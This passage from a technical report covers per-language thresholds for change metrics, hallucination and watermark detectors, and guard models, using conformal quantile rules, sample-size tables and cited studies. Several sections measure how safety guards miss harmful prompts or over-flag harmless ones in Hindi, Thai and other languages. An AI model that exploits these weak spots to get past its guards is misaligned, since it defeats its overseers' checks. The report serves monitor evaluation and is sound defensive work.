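A small loss can also be misleading when the model was already failing before compression. Qwen 3.5 4B answered 3.6% of the Hindi questions correctly before compression and 1.5% after. The questions had ten options, so guessing would have scored 10%. The model was mostly failing to give a valid answer, so the 2.1-point drop is almost no evidence of what compression did to its Hindi.

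Compression could also do real harm in some languages by leaving the model unable to produce some of their tokens. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* found that compressed versions of a multilingual Qwen model could no longer produce 27% of their Korean tokens and 23% of their Thai ones, compared with 0.3% of their Latin ones. The model can often spell the same word with other tokens, so these percentages don't directly measure lost accuracy. Averaging perplexity over all languages could easily hide the problem.

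### The study that found no disproportionate harm

Borgersen and Goodwin asked a narrower question than the other studies, although their title seems to contradict those studies. Their compression method uses a sample text to decide which weights need more bits. They prepared this text in English, Norwegian and Malayalam, compressed Llama 3.3 70B with each version, and tested the compressed models on questions in English and Norwegian. The language of the sample text made no significant difference after they corrected for multiple tests.

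This suggests that using English sample text didn't noticeably harm the model's Norwegian. It doesn't show that compression harms all languages equally, because both test languages use the Latin alphabet and the statistical tests compared sample texts rather than the loss in Norwegian with the loss in English.

The test would also often miss a difference of less than 2 points, because with 2,000 questions and about 80% correct answers, the standard error is 0.9 points. The multiple-choice part also restricted the model to the valid options, which rules out the kind of failure Soualhi saw in Hindi, where the model didn't give a valid answer.

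### How far the metric explains the disagreement

The clearest evidence comes from studies that applied several measures to the same compressed model. In Marchisio and colleagues' results, switching from benchmarks to human judgments removes or reverses the gap between scripts. In Thomas's results, switching from perplexity to accuracy makes the gap much smaller but does not reverse it. The choice of metric can therefore produce much of the disagreement even when the models are the same.

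The choice of metric probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two studies' results. Borgersen and Goodwin used a model more than 20 times as large as Thomas's, and larger models tend to tolerate compression better. In Marchisio and colleagues' tests, 4-bit compression lowered scores outside English by an average of 0.9% for the 103-billion-parameter model and 2.8% for the 35-billion-parameter model. The studies also used different languages and compression methods, and no one has run all the measures on the same set of models.

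There is good evidence that heavy compression of small models can do more harm outside English. The evidence that compression does more harm in non-Latin scripts as a group is weaker, particularly for mildly compressed large models. A developer who finds a gap in perplexity or KL divergence should confirm it with a task on which the old version scores well above chance in every language.

### Metrics in languages where the model is weak

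Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (January 2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, found that a metric based on a model doesn't always work badly in languages where the model performs badly. They tested hallucination detectors, which estimate whether a model's answer is false, on four Mistral and Llama models with questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

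The detectors were measured by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen false answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was 66% lower in Urdu than in English, while the AUROC of a detector that uses a model's internal activations was only 11% lower.

These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 but an accuracy near zero on open questions. An 11% drop takes AUROC from 0.79 to about 0.70, which removes 30% of its margin above guessing. That 30% is still less than half the relative loss in accuracy.

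On multiple-choice science questions, the advantage mostly disappears. Accuracy was 31% lower in Bengali than in English and AUROC was 18% lower, but both lost about half of their margin over guessing. The finding is therefore stronger for factual recall than for detectors in general.

Detection also depends on training the detector in the language where it will run. When Datta and colleagues trained a similar detector only on English examples of the capitals questions, its AUROC fell from 0.80 in English to about 0.52 in Urdu, barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages together raised the Urdu AUROC to about 0.67. This was a sensitivity failure, but the model's activations still contained the information needed to detect false answers in Urdu.

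AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can't reveal a calibration failure. A detector could have an AUROC of 0.80 in both English and Bengali and still flag twice as many correct answers in Bengali at the threshold chosen for English.

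## Setting a threshold for each language

If a metric has only a calibration failure, the developer can keep it and give each language its own threshold. The usual method is to collect null scores for each language, which are the metric's values when nothing relevant has changed, and set the threshold above most of them.

### From null scores to a threshold

The procedure has four steps for each language:

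1. Collect $n$ null scores, for example from separate pairs of runs of the unchanged model. If the monitor will judge averages over 500 prompts, each null score has to be an average over 500 prompts too.
2. Choose the false-alarm rate $\alpha$ to tolerate.
3. Sort the null scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position $k$ as the threshold.
4. Apply the threshold to new null scores and count the false alarms.

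The position in step 3, rounded up to a whole number, is

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil, \qquad \tau_\ell = s_{(k)}$$

With 199 null scores and a tolerated rate of 5%, $k$ is 190. Suppose the 190th score is 0.025 in English and 0.08 in Swahili. An update that scores 0.03 in English and 0.06 in Swahili then sets off the alarm only in English, although its Swahili score is twice as high.

This rule comes from conformal prediction, a family of methods that works for any distribution of scores. It assumes only that old and new null scores are exchangeable, so a new null score is equally likely to land at any of the $n+1$ positions in the combined ranking. Of those positions, $n+1-k$ are above the threshold, which is at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the total.

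The position $k$ can't be larger than $n$, so the rule needs at least $1/\alpha - 1$ null scores, which is 99 for a false-alarm rate of 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With exactly that many, the threshold is the highest null score. With fewer, conformal methods set the threshold to infinity, as *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) explains for classifiers. A change monitor with that threshold would never raise an alarm.

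The same null scores can also turn a new score $s$ into a p-value, which has the same meaning in every language:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s_i \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

If 2 of 99 null scores are at least as high as the new one, $p$ is 0.03. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) studies this approach for detecting outliers using only normal examples, which closely matches the task of a change monitor.

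### How far the real rate can stray

A tolerated rate of 1% is an average over all the null samples the developer might have drawn. The threshold from one particular sample has its own false-alarm rate, which could be higher or lower. Using the formula in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025), this rate follows a beta distribution:

$$\mathrm{FA}_\ell \sim \mathrm{Beta}(n+1-k,\; k)$$

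| Null scores | Tolerated rate | Real rate, in 90% of samples |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 10% | 5.5% to 15.4% |
| 99 | 1% | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 999 | 10% | 8.5% to 11.6% |
| 999 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.005% to 0.3% |

The minimum of 99 examples is therefore enough to set a threshold, but the real rate could easily be three times the intended one. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 examples for most purposes. That is reasonable for a 1% rate but only the minimum for 0.1%.

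Chance also affects the held-out test in step 4. Among 200 new null scores, a true false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 2 false alarms on average and a rate of 3% would produce 6, so a count of 4 is consistent with either rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 new null scores with no false alarms.

Monitoring many languages requires stricter thresholds. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per language, 50 independent languages would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of checks. Lowering the rate to 0.1% per language reduces that to about 5%, but requires 999 null scores in every language, or about 50,000 in total.

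### Separate thresholds for African languages

The clearest test of separate thresholds is *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, September 2026). Vangala and Vangala trained one small text classifier to sort news articles in 16 languages used in Africa into seven topics. For each article, the system keeps every topic whose probability is above a threshold. If exactly one topic remains, the system assigns it automatically. Otherwise, the article goes to a person.

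The cut-off was chosen with the quantile rule to give 90% coverage, meaning that the correct topic is among those kept for 90% of articles. A single cut-off for all languages averaged 90.2% coverage, but coverage was only 77.5% in Somali, 83.7% in Tigrinya and 86.8% in Swahili, compared with 96.4% in Nigerian Pidgin. The pooled data came mostly from languages with more examples and more confident predictions, so the cut-off excluded the correct topic too often in Somali.

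Separate cut-offs brought every language to between 89.1% and 91.0% without retraining, but they sent more articles to human reviewers. The share of Somali articles sent for review rose from 9.5% to 42.9%, while the share across all languages rose from 6.6% to 10.1%. The topics the system assigned to Somali articles on its own were correct 94.4% of the time, up from 79.5%.

A separate cut-off can also show that a model is useless in a language. A second test measured how well a model classified the sentiment of tweets, including tweets in Oromo, a language it had not been trained on. With the pooled cut-off, the model labelled 9.3% of the Oromo tweets automatically and got 33.8% of those right, about the same as guessing among three options. With a cut-off set for Oromo alone, 96.8% of the Oromo tweets went to a person.

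### Why 100 to 200 labels were enough

Vangala and Vangala conclude that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language are enough. Across random splits of the data, the standard deviation of coverage was about 3 points with 100 examples and 2 points with 200, as expected from the beta distribution.

An error of 3 points is tolerable when the target is 90%, because the share of misses then usually falls between 5% and 15%. But when the target is a false-alarm rate of 1%, 100 examples give a standard deviation of about 1 point, which is as large as the rate itself. Matching the relative precision of the African-language study would take about 1,100 null scores for a 1% rate and more than 11,000 for a 0.1% rate.

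The number of labels needed also depends on what the threshold has to guarantee. In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested three commercial decision models, which return a probability for each option of a multiple-choice question. Software using these models acts on an answer only if its probability reaches a threshold. For one model, they used 83 labels per language to find the lowest threshold that kept the error rate among the answers acted on at or below 5%. On new data, the error rate exceeded 5% in 47% of cases, because a threshold that only just meets the target on one sample will miss it on another about half the time.

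A stricter procedure accepts a threshold only if the labels show with 90% confidence that it meets the target. With 300 labels per language, this procedure found an acceptable threshold in 63% of cases for one model and 55% for another. For the third model, it succeeded in only 18% of cases even with 500 labels.

### Why the examples must come from live traffic

The quantile rule fails if the examples used to set the threshold differ from the text it is applied to. Vangala and Vangala's main results used random splits of the data. When they set thresholds on the tweet collection's official development set and tested them on its official test set, coverage fell to 79.8% in Moroccan Arabic and 84.8% in Nigerian Pidgin. Random splits of the same tweets gave 90% in both languages, so the two official sets must differ in some way.

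Even typing errors can make a threshold miss its accuracy target. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) set thresholds on clean English text so that at least 95% of the automatic answers from Jev, a commercial decision model, would be correct. Adding typos and removing punctuation lowered Jev's overall accuracy only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but the share of thresholds that missed the 95% target rose from 0% to 75%.

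A change of language has the same effect. Brom's English thresholds met the target in only 8 of 51 other language versions of the same requests. In English, 96.2% of automatic answers were correct, 1.2 points above the target, and every language version where accuracy fell by at least that much missed it. The thresholds failed to transfer even though the model's probabilities were well calibrated in every language, with an average error of at most 3 points.

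Setting a threshold in the new language helps, but it can't make up for a model that is worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones in that language. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 decision models in 14 languages. A threshold that gave 95% accuracy in English gave 90.0% in Tamil. Resetting the threshold to restore 95% accuracy in Tamil reduced the share of Tamil questions answered automatically from 80% to 60%, while the share in English was 85%. Part of the reason was a sensitivity failure, since the models' AUROC for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones was 0.895 in English and 0.853 in Tamil.

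### Cut-offs and fragmentation in entity recognition

If the best threshold depended in a simple way on how finely a tokenizer splits a language, the developer could calculate it without collecting any scores. Golde, Haller and Akbik (2026), in *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?*, report some evidence for such a link. Named entity recognition finds names of people, places and organizations in text. Their models, trained on English examples, score every possible stretch of tokens and report those above a cut-off. The researchers looked for the cut-off with the best balance between missed names and false ones:

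| Language | Tokens per character | Best cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.263 | 0.60 |
| German | 0.283 | 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.289 | 0.55 |
| French | 0.338 | 0.45 |
| Arabic | 0.442 | 0.45 |
| Hindi | 0.548 | 0.50 |
| Japanese | 1.118 | 0.25 |
| Chinese | 1.175 | 0.30 |

Golde and colleagues suggest that more tokens produce more candidate stretches for each name, which spreads the probability among them and lowers the best cut-off. The rank correlation in the table is −0.89, but it covers only eight languages, and much of the trend depends on Chinese and Japanese. Among the other six, the correlation is −0.79, which isn't statistically significant, and Hindi has a higher cut-off than French even though it is split more finely.

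Tokens per character also exaggerates the fragmentation of Chinese. At these rates, a 90-character English sentence takes about 24 tokens, and its 30-character Chinese translation takes about 35. The translation therefore uses 1.5 times as many tokens as the English sentence, even though Chinese has 4.5 times as many tokens per character.

The best threshold also changed with the languages in the training data, so the tokenizer alone doesn't determine it. This table is a good reason to check thresholds in languages whose text the tokenizer splits heavily, but it can't be used to calculate them. Golde and colleagues still use one threshold for all languages in their finished model (0.3 for the better version), because separate ones would require labelled data in each of more than 100 languages.

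### Misplaced threshold or missing signal

A detection rate near zero can mean that the threshold is too high or that the scores contain no useful signal. In *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking*, Nemecek, Zafar and colleagues (2026) separate these explanations for watermark detectors. A watermark is a statistical pattern added to a model's text so that others can recognize the text later. They tested six watermarking methods on three model families in 11 languages, with 500 watermarked and 500 ordinary texts for each combination.

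Nemecek and colleagues used the ordinary texts' scores as the null scores. They set thresholds for a 1% false-alarm rate, first one for all languages together and then one for each language. They also calculated AUC (also called AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. A high AUC alongside a low detection rate therefore suggests that the threshold is in the wrong place.

| Watermark and model | AUC | Detection, shared threshold | Detection, separate thresholds |
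|---|---|---|---|
| Unigram, Gemma base | 0.986 | 0.000 | 0.799 |
| XSIR, Qwen base | 0.978 | 0.215 | 0.794 |
| KGW, Gemma base | 0.997 | 0.969 | 0.974 |
| SynthID, Gemma base | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| KGW, Gemma chat | 0.900 | 0.389 | 0.411 |
| EXPEdit, Gemma chat | 0.621 | 0.225 | 0.237 |

In the first row, the shared threshold detected nothing in any language, although the watermark was easy to distinguish from ordinary text. Setting a separate threshold for each language raised detection to at least 0.958 in nine languages, but detection stayed at zero in Hindi and Vietnamese.

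The underlying problem was that Gemma sometimes continued a prompt in the wrong language. Including those texts in the null data raised the shared threshold from 4.53 to 14.14. With only text in the right language, even the shared threshold detected 98.7% of watermarked texts. A threshold for a 1% false-positive rate depends on the few highest null scores, so about six extreme texts out of 500 are enough to make it far too high. The developer should therefore read the highest-scoring null texts before adopting a separate threshold for each language.

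The same filtering made no difference in the second row, so the scores really differed between languages. Separate thresholds helped ten languages but reduced detection in Hindi from 0.82 to about 0.53. Ordinary Hindi text had therefore been exceeding the shared threshold more than 1% of the time, and Hindi's high detection rate had come partly from allowing too many false alarms.

Separate thresholds would improve almost nothing in the middle two rows, because the shared one already works there. In the last row, the scores barely separate the two kinds of text, so no threshold can work well.

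The chat version of Gemma with the KGW watermark is harder to classify. Separate thresholds improved detection by less than 0.05 in 14 of the 18 combinations of chat model and watermark that Nemecek and colleagues tested, so the position of the threshold explains little of the poor detection in chat models. They describe it as mostly a calibration problem, however, because AUC is nearly always above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even an AUC of 0.90 would mean detecting only about 30% of watermarked texts at a 1% false-alarm rate, if both sets of scores followed normal distributions with the same spread. For strict thresholds, the developer should look at the detection rate at the chosen false-alarm rate as well as AUC.

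### What carries over to change metrics

These studies all concern classifier and detector scores, and none sets thresholds for KL divergence or embedding distance between two versions of a model. The quantile rule and its sample sizes still apply to these metrics, because they depend only on the order of the scores. The size of the gaps between languages doesn't carry over. Somali needed a different cut-off because the classifier made less confident predictions in Somali, while a change metric's Somali scores depend on things like token counts and the encoder's baseline.

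Null scores can be easier to collect for a change metric than for a classifier, which needs people to label examples in every language. Comparing two runs of an unchanged model takes only prompts and computing time. Repeated runs on the same 20 prompts don't replace new prompts, because they don't show how scores vary from one prompt to another.

Comparing two runs of an unchanged model gives an auditor the right null, but that null is too strict for a developer who has just retrained a model. The KL divergence between the two runs on a fixed text is close to zero, so a threshold based on it would flag almost every update. The developer needs a threshold based on scores from past updates that turned out to be harmless.

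Past harmless updates are scarce. If one is scored on 1,000 prompts, all the scores reflect that same update, and the next harmless update may shift every score in a different direction. An alarm about the update as a whole can therefore use only one null score per language from each past harmless update. With 19 such updates, the lowest false-alarm rate the rule can support is 5%. A developer with fewer can use the highest score so far as a provisional limit, but can't attach a reliable error rate to it.

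A threshold based on null scores also controls only false alarms. Nemecek and colleagues could measure detection because they had watermarked texts as well as ordinary ones. The equivalent for a change metric is a set of changes known to be harmful, such as answers with errors inserted in every language. Without such a set, a threshold could meet its 1% false-alarm target in Swahili while missing most harmful updates there.

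### Mixed-language text and language identification

Separate thresholds require the monitor to identify the language of each text. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of Swahili texts as English, and unchanged Swahili texts nearly always score above the English threshold. Even if the Swahili threshold has a false-alarm rate of 1%, the overall rate for Swahili texts is $0.9 \cdot 1\% + 10\%$, or about 10.9%.

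One remedy is to group the null scores by the language that the identification program reports, even when it is wrong. If live traffic goes through the same program, the quantile rule then holds for every reported language. The rule isn't guaranteed to hold for the speakers of each language, so a small group whose language the program often misidentifies can still get many false alarms.

An update can also change the language of the answers. If the old version answered in Swahili and the new one answers in English, a threshold based on the language of the new answer would depend on the change the monitor is meant to detect. It is safer to base the threshold on the language of the prompt, which stays the same. Wrong-language answers are common enough to count separately. In the watermark audit, Mistral's chat model answered only 52.2% of Hindi prompts in Hindi, even without a watermark.

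Text that mixes languages, such as a Bengali explanation full of English programming terms, may not match the null scores of either language. Averaging the two thresholds has no statistical justification. If mixed text is common, the developer can treat it as a separate group with its own null scores. If it's rare, the higher of the two thresholds will usually produce fewer false alarms, but the lower one will detect more changes.

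A group of leftover texts can be too small for setting a threshold. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audits a content moderation system and includes a group of items whose language the identification program couldn't determine. The system wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 harmless items in this group, compared with 4 of 46 in English. This difference of 8 percentage points could easily be due to chance. With 12 null scores, the quantile rule can't support a false-alarm rate below 7.7%.

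### Languages with too little data

When a language has too few null scores, the developer can pool it with others. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) describes a method that groups rare categories with similar score distributions and sets one threshold per group. The guarantee holds for each category only if the scores within its group are exchangeable. Otherwise it holds only for the group on average, which is the problem Somali had with the pooled cut-off.

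Grouping by script or language family is simpler, because it requires no scores. In the watermark audit, differences between families explained 88% to 89% of the inequality in detection, compared with about 70% if languages were assigned to families at random. Families also explained more than scripts did. But six of the eight families contained only one language, so this is weak evidence that languages within a family can share a threshold.

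Amharic and Tigrinya are a counterexample from the African-language study. Both are Semitic languages written in the Ethiopic script, but with separate cut-offs the classifier sent less than 5% of Amharic news to a person and 26.4% of Tigrinya news. The right way to group languages can also depend on the model. Du and colleagues found that accuracy in Tamil was 14 to 18 points lower than in English for all eight models built on Qwen3.8, but only 3 to 6 points lower for the other 17.

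Script and family are therefore reasonable starting points for choosing groups, but the developer should check the groups against whatever null scores exist before using them. Even 20 scores from a language can reveal a large mismatch. If 8 of them exceed a group threshold meant for a 5% false-alarm rate, the language doesn't belong in that group.

Machine-translating English prompts is another way to get more data, but it may produce text that is too easy. Du and colleagues gave their models the same Tamil reading questions in two translations. Accuracy was 15.3 points lower than in English with the human translation and 6.2 points lower with a language model's translation. If null scores are also lower on machine-translated text, a threshold based on it will cause too many false alarms on messages people write themselves.

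For metrics that compare finished answers, the developer could also translate the answers into English and use the English threshold. Yao and colleagues translated the inputs to decision models. With one fixed threshold, the software had acted on correct answers 9 to 12 percentage points more often in English than in other languages, and translation reduced the gap to about 1 point. But translation can remove or add differences between two answers, so the developer would need separate null scores from translated answers.

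### Thresholds for pairs of languages

Some monitors compare answers across languages, for example to check whether a model gives the same advice in Swahili as in English. The threshold then has to fit the pair of languages. In *Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data*, Ibrahim, Li and colleagues (2026) propose this for filtering translations. For a source sentence $x$ and a candidate translation $y$, they accept the pair if

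$$\cos\big(f_d(x), f_d(y)\big) \ge \tau_d$$

where both the encoder $f_d$ and the threshold $\tau_d$ depend on the translation direction $d$.

They compared how well four encoders found the correct translation of a sentence in 6,654 translation directions. The encoder with the best average was the best choice in only 3,047 of them. Jina-v3 had the lowest average but was the best in 1,540. These results support choosing an encoder for each direction, but they don't show how much the thresholds should differ, because the test used only the ranking of the candidate translations.

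The number of null scores needed grows quickly with the number of languages. Twenty languages form 190 pairs, so collecting 99 null scores per pair would require 18,810. Comparing each language only with English reduces this to 19 pairs and 1,881 scores. For this kind of monitor, a null score comes from two answers with the same meaning in different languages, so rerunning an unchanged model isn't enough. Someone who reads both languages has to confirm that the answers agree.

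## Running safety monitors and evaluations fairly across languages

When software acts on a score, a threshold that fits only English affects how the software treats people who write in other languages. The clearest example is a toxicity classifier, which scores how harmful a single text is. Developers can also use the classifier as an output-change metric by comparing the share of answers it flags before and after an update, so differences in how it scores each language affect that comparison too.

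### German tweets and the Perspective API

Perspective API, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Its users usually treat texts above a threshold of 0.5 to 0.7 as toxic. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 10,000 German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into English and counted how many a moderator would remove in each language at various thresholds.

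At the recommended threshold of 0.7, the moderator would remove about ten times as many tweets in German as in English. Across all thresholds, the median increase was 430%, which means 5.3 times as many, although the paper summarizes it as four times more.

Translation might have softened the tweets, which would make the English scores too low. To check this, the researchers translated Italian tweets into English, and the scores barely changed. They also translated Italian tweets into both German and English, and the German versions again scored higher. The second check is better because it compares two machine translations.

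The cause is unknown. A few exact values accounted for more than 10% of the scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault in the model. Particular words don't explain the pattern, and neither do umlauts, since Swedish tweets didn't show it. Nogara and colleagues also found that the gap between the German and English scores grew with the German score (correlation 0.9), and concluded that the bias is worst for the most toxic tweets. That conclusion is doubtful because most English scores were near zero, so the gap nearly equaled the German score.

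The study has no human ratings of the tweets, so it can't establish which language's scores were more accurate. It also doesn't show whether this was only a calibration failure, which a higher German threshold would fix.

Perspective API shuts down on 31 December 2026. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that use or study it in *Bye Bye Perspective API* and drew lessons for its successors. They point out that a score of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any particular probability of harm or level of agreement among readers. The API also scores some text too high and some too low. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

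Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every update. When researchers rescored a well-known benchmark with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. A threshold is therefore valid for only one version of a classifier, and after the shutdown nobody can collect new null scores for this classifier. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts. They want future tools to tie every result to a fixed version and to report performance separately for each language.

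### Error rates of current guard models

Many developers now screen prompts and answers with guard models, language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), the technical report for a guard model in two sizes, gives rates of false alarms and missed harm by language group. Missed harm is the share of harmful prompts that the guard let through.

| Language group | False alarms, 0.8 billion parameters | Missed harm, 0.8 billion | False alarms, 4 billion | Missed harm, 4 billion |
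|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Arabic script | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |

The last two rows probably describe only Hindi and Thai. The report's overall false-alarm rates, 23.9% and 19.2%, match these figures if each group is weighted by its number of languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public test in 17 languages. Hindi is the only Indic language in that test, and Thai is the only Southeast Asian one.

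An early version of the guard learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. The developers had translated only the harmful training prompts, so non-Latin text in the training data was almost always harmful. The guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The developers then translated harmless prompts as well.

In the released version, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic-script prompts cause about as many false alarms as English ones, so script alone can't explain the errors. The developers attribute the high false-alarm rates for Indic and Southeast Asian languages partly to a shortage of harmful training examples, which made up 28.7% and 30.1% of the data for those groups, compared with 45.4% for English. But the share was even lower for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), so this explanation doesn't fit the results in the table.

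*HaloGuard 1.0* compares these rates with a 4.3% false-alarm rate from a different set of English benchmarks, which makes the Chinese, Japanese and Korean group look about five times worse than English. The group's rate is almost equal to the English rate when both are measured on the same test.

Larger guards seem to have a milder version of the problem. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested guards that check the steps of an AI agent. Those with at least 12 billion parameters caught as many attacks in other languages as in English, but some blocked harmless steps more often than in English, by up to about 5 percentage points. One guard's rate rose by 4.7 points in German, which uses the same script as English, so a different script can't be the only cause.

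The monitor that does best in English may not do best in other languages. In *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 2.4% of legitimate emails in English, and GPT-4o wrongly flagged 10.0%. Across Bengali, Chinese and Hindi translations of the emails, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 24.1% and GPT-4o averaged 13.7%. A developer who chose between them on the English results would have picked the one with more false alarms in the other three languages. Both models are now old, and the test had only 170 legitimate emails per language.

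The share of harmful prompts that a guard misses also varies by language. Yang, Dan and colleagues (2025), in *MrGuard*, tested Aegis 2.0, a guard trained on English data, on a set of harmful prompts. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 53% in a group of languages that included English and 19% in another group. With no harmless prompts in the set, F1 depends only on the detection rate, so these scores correspond to detection rates of roughly 36% and 11%.

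### Why false alarms alone are misleading

A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that a guard works in a language, because a guard that flags nothing there also has no false alarms. On the harder prompts in Zhao, Chen and colleagues' *BabelSafe* (2026), a test that covers 13 language settings, the largest Qwen3Guard model flagged almost no harmless prompts but caught only 4% of the harmful ones. These results don't show that language caused the misses, because they pool all the languages and the test applies rules from regional AI laws and policies that may differ from the guard's own.

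Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, tested five open moderation systems, from a keyword list to two current guard models, in 11 languages. The test cases included pairs that share a word but use it differently, such as a swear word in an insult and in "That's a great fucking idea." A system passed in a language if it ranked harmful cases above harmless ones about as reliably as an individual native speaker could tell them apart.

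The systems fell short in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. More capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters, so the gap between the best and worst languages grew. Sabadin and colleagues also found that reporting only false positives can make the language a system reads worst look the most fairly treated.

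The measured gap between the best and worst language is biased upward, because chance alone produces a gap. Suppose a guard has a true false-alarm rate of 10% in each of 11 languages, and the developer tests it on 200 harmless texts per language. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 2.1 percentage points, and the highest and lowest rates will differ by an average of nearly 7 points, so a gap of that size is not evidence of unequal treatment.

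### Three meanings of fair

A developer could call a monitor fair if it has the same threshold, false-alarm rate or detection rate in every language.

Using the same threshold for every language is the simplest policy. It doesn't require identifying the language, so it works the same way on mixed-language text, and everyone can see that the same rule applies to all. It would also treat equal risks equally if a score of 0.7 meant a 70% chance of harm in every language. Perspective's scores weren't calibrated this way, so German speakers faced a stricter standard under a shared threshold.

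The argument for equal false-alarm rates is that people who have done nothing wrong should face the same risk of losing a post or waiting for a review, whatever language they use. Null scores are enough to set thresholds that equalize these rates, but they don't guarantee that the monitor will detect harmful cases. The people affected by those cases often speak the same language as the people wrongly flagged.

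Equal detection rates give each language the same protection. This matters most when a missed case is much worse than a false alarm, for example when an update makes a model give dangerous medical advice in Swahili. To set the thresholds, the developer needs known harmful cases in every language, which are harder to collect than null scores.

The three policies can conflict. Suppose a monitor's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Unchanged cases centre on 0 in both English and Swahili, while changed cases centre on 3 in English and 1.5 in Swahili. With a threshold $\tau$, changed cases centred on $\mu$ and the standard normal distribution function $\Phi$, the false-alarm and detection rates are

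$$\mathrm{FA} = 1 - \Phi(\tau), \qquad \mathrm{D} = \Phi(\mu - \tau)$$

| Policy | Threshold, English | Threshold, Swahili | False alarms, English | False alarms, Swahili | Detection, English | Detection, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same threshold or same false-alarm rate | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1% | 1% | 75% | 20% |
| Same detection rate | 2.33 | 0.83 | 1% | 20% | 75% | 75% |

Using the same threshold for both languages gives them the same false-alarm rate here, because unchanged cases score alike in both, but it misses 80% of the changed Swahili cases. Lowering the Swahili threshold until the detection rate matches that for English raises the Swahili false-alarm rate to 20%.

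How much those false alarms matter depends on how rare real changes are. If 100 of 10,000 Swahili cases have changed, the lower threshold produces 75 correct alarms and about 2,020 false ones, so fewer than 4% of alarms are correct, compared with 43% in English.

A developer could also equalize detection rates by raising the English threshold to 3.83, but the monitor would then catch only 20% of changes in either language. This wouldn't help Swahili speakers, so a fairness target should include a minimum detection rate.

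A pure calibration failure creates no such conflict. If every Swahili score were 1 point higher than its English counterpart, the shared threshold of 2.33 would give Swahili a 9% false-alarm rate and a 95% detection rate. Raising the Swahili threshold to 3.33 would bring these to 1% and 75%, the same as in English. The trade-off in the table comes from the smaller distance between changed and unchanged cases, which no threshold can alter:

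$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{D}) + \Phi^{-1}(1 - \mathrm{FA})$$

For the smaller HaloGuard model, this formula gives a distance of about 3.5 in English and 1.1 in the Indic group, which is probably Hindi. Raising the Indic threshold until false alarms fell to the English rate of 22% would make the guard miss about 37% of harmful Indic prompts instead of 6%. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread, but it suggests that most of the problem is a sensitivity failure.

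If a monitor averages scores over many prompts, adding prompts also increases the distance. Using four times as many Swahili prompts halves the random variation in the average, so a distance of 1.5 standard deviations becomes 3, and both error rates then match English. However, more prompts don't reduce the variation between one harmless update and the next, and they don't help a guard that judges single messages, because it doesn't average scores.

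The fairest policy depends on what an alarm does. If an alarm deletes someone's message, a 20% false-alarm rate in one language is hard to defend. If it only sends an update to an engineer for review, the extra reviews may be justified to protect Swahili users as well as English ones.

### Separate thresholds or translation into English

Translating every text into English before scoring may avoid the need for separate thresholds, provided the translation preserves what the evaluator measures. Gupta, Mehta and colleagues (2025) recommend this method in *Found in Translation* for comparing a model's answers across languages, because most automatic evaluators work best in English.

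They tested that assumption by translating English answers into another language and back, then measuring how much of the information matched the original. A perfect match would score 1. Scores ranged from 0.86 in Japanese and Tamil to 0.94 in Russian and Spanish. A change metric based on this score would therefore show a change of 0.14 in Japanese and 0.06 in Spanish even if the model's answer stayed the same.

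These figures can't be read directly as a monitor's error rates. A monitor translates each answer only once, which should lose less than a round trip, but a round trip can hide errors if the translator reverses its own mistakes. Either way, the developer needs null scores from translated text in each language.

Translation has advantages over separate thresholds. An English scorer may distinguish cases that a Swahili scorer confuses, and the developer doesn't have to find a good scorer for every language.

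The main drawback is that some changes disappear in translation:

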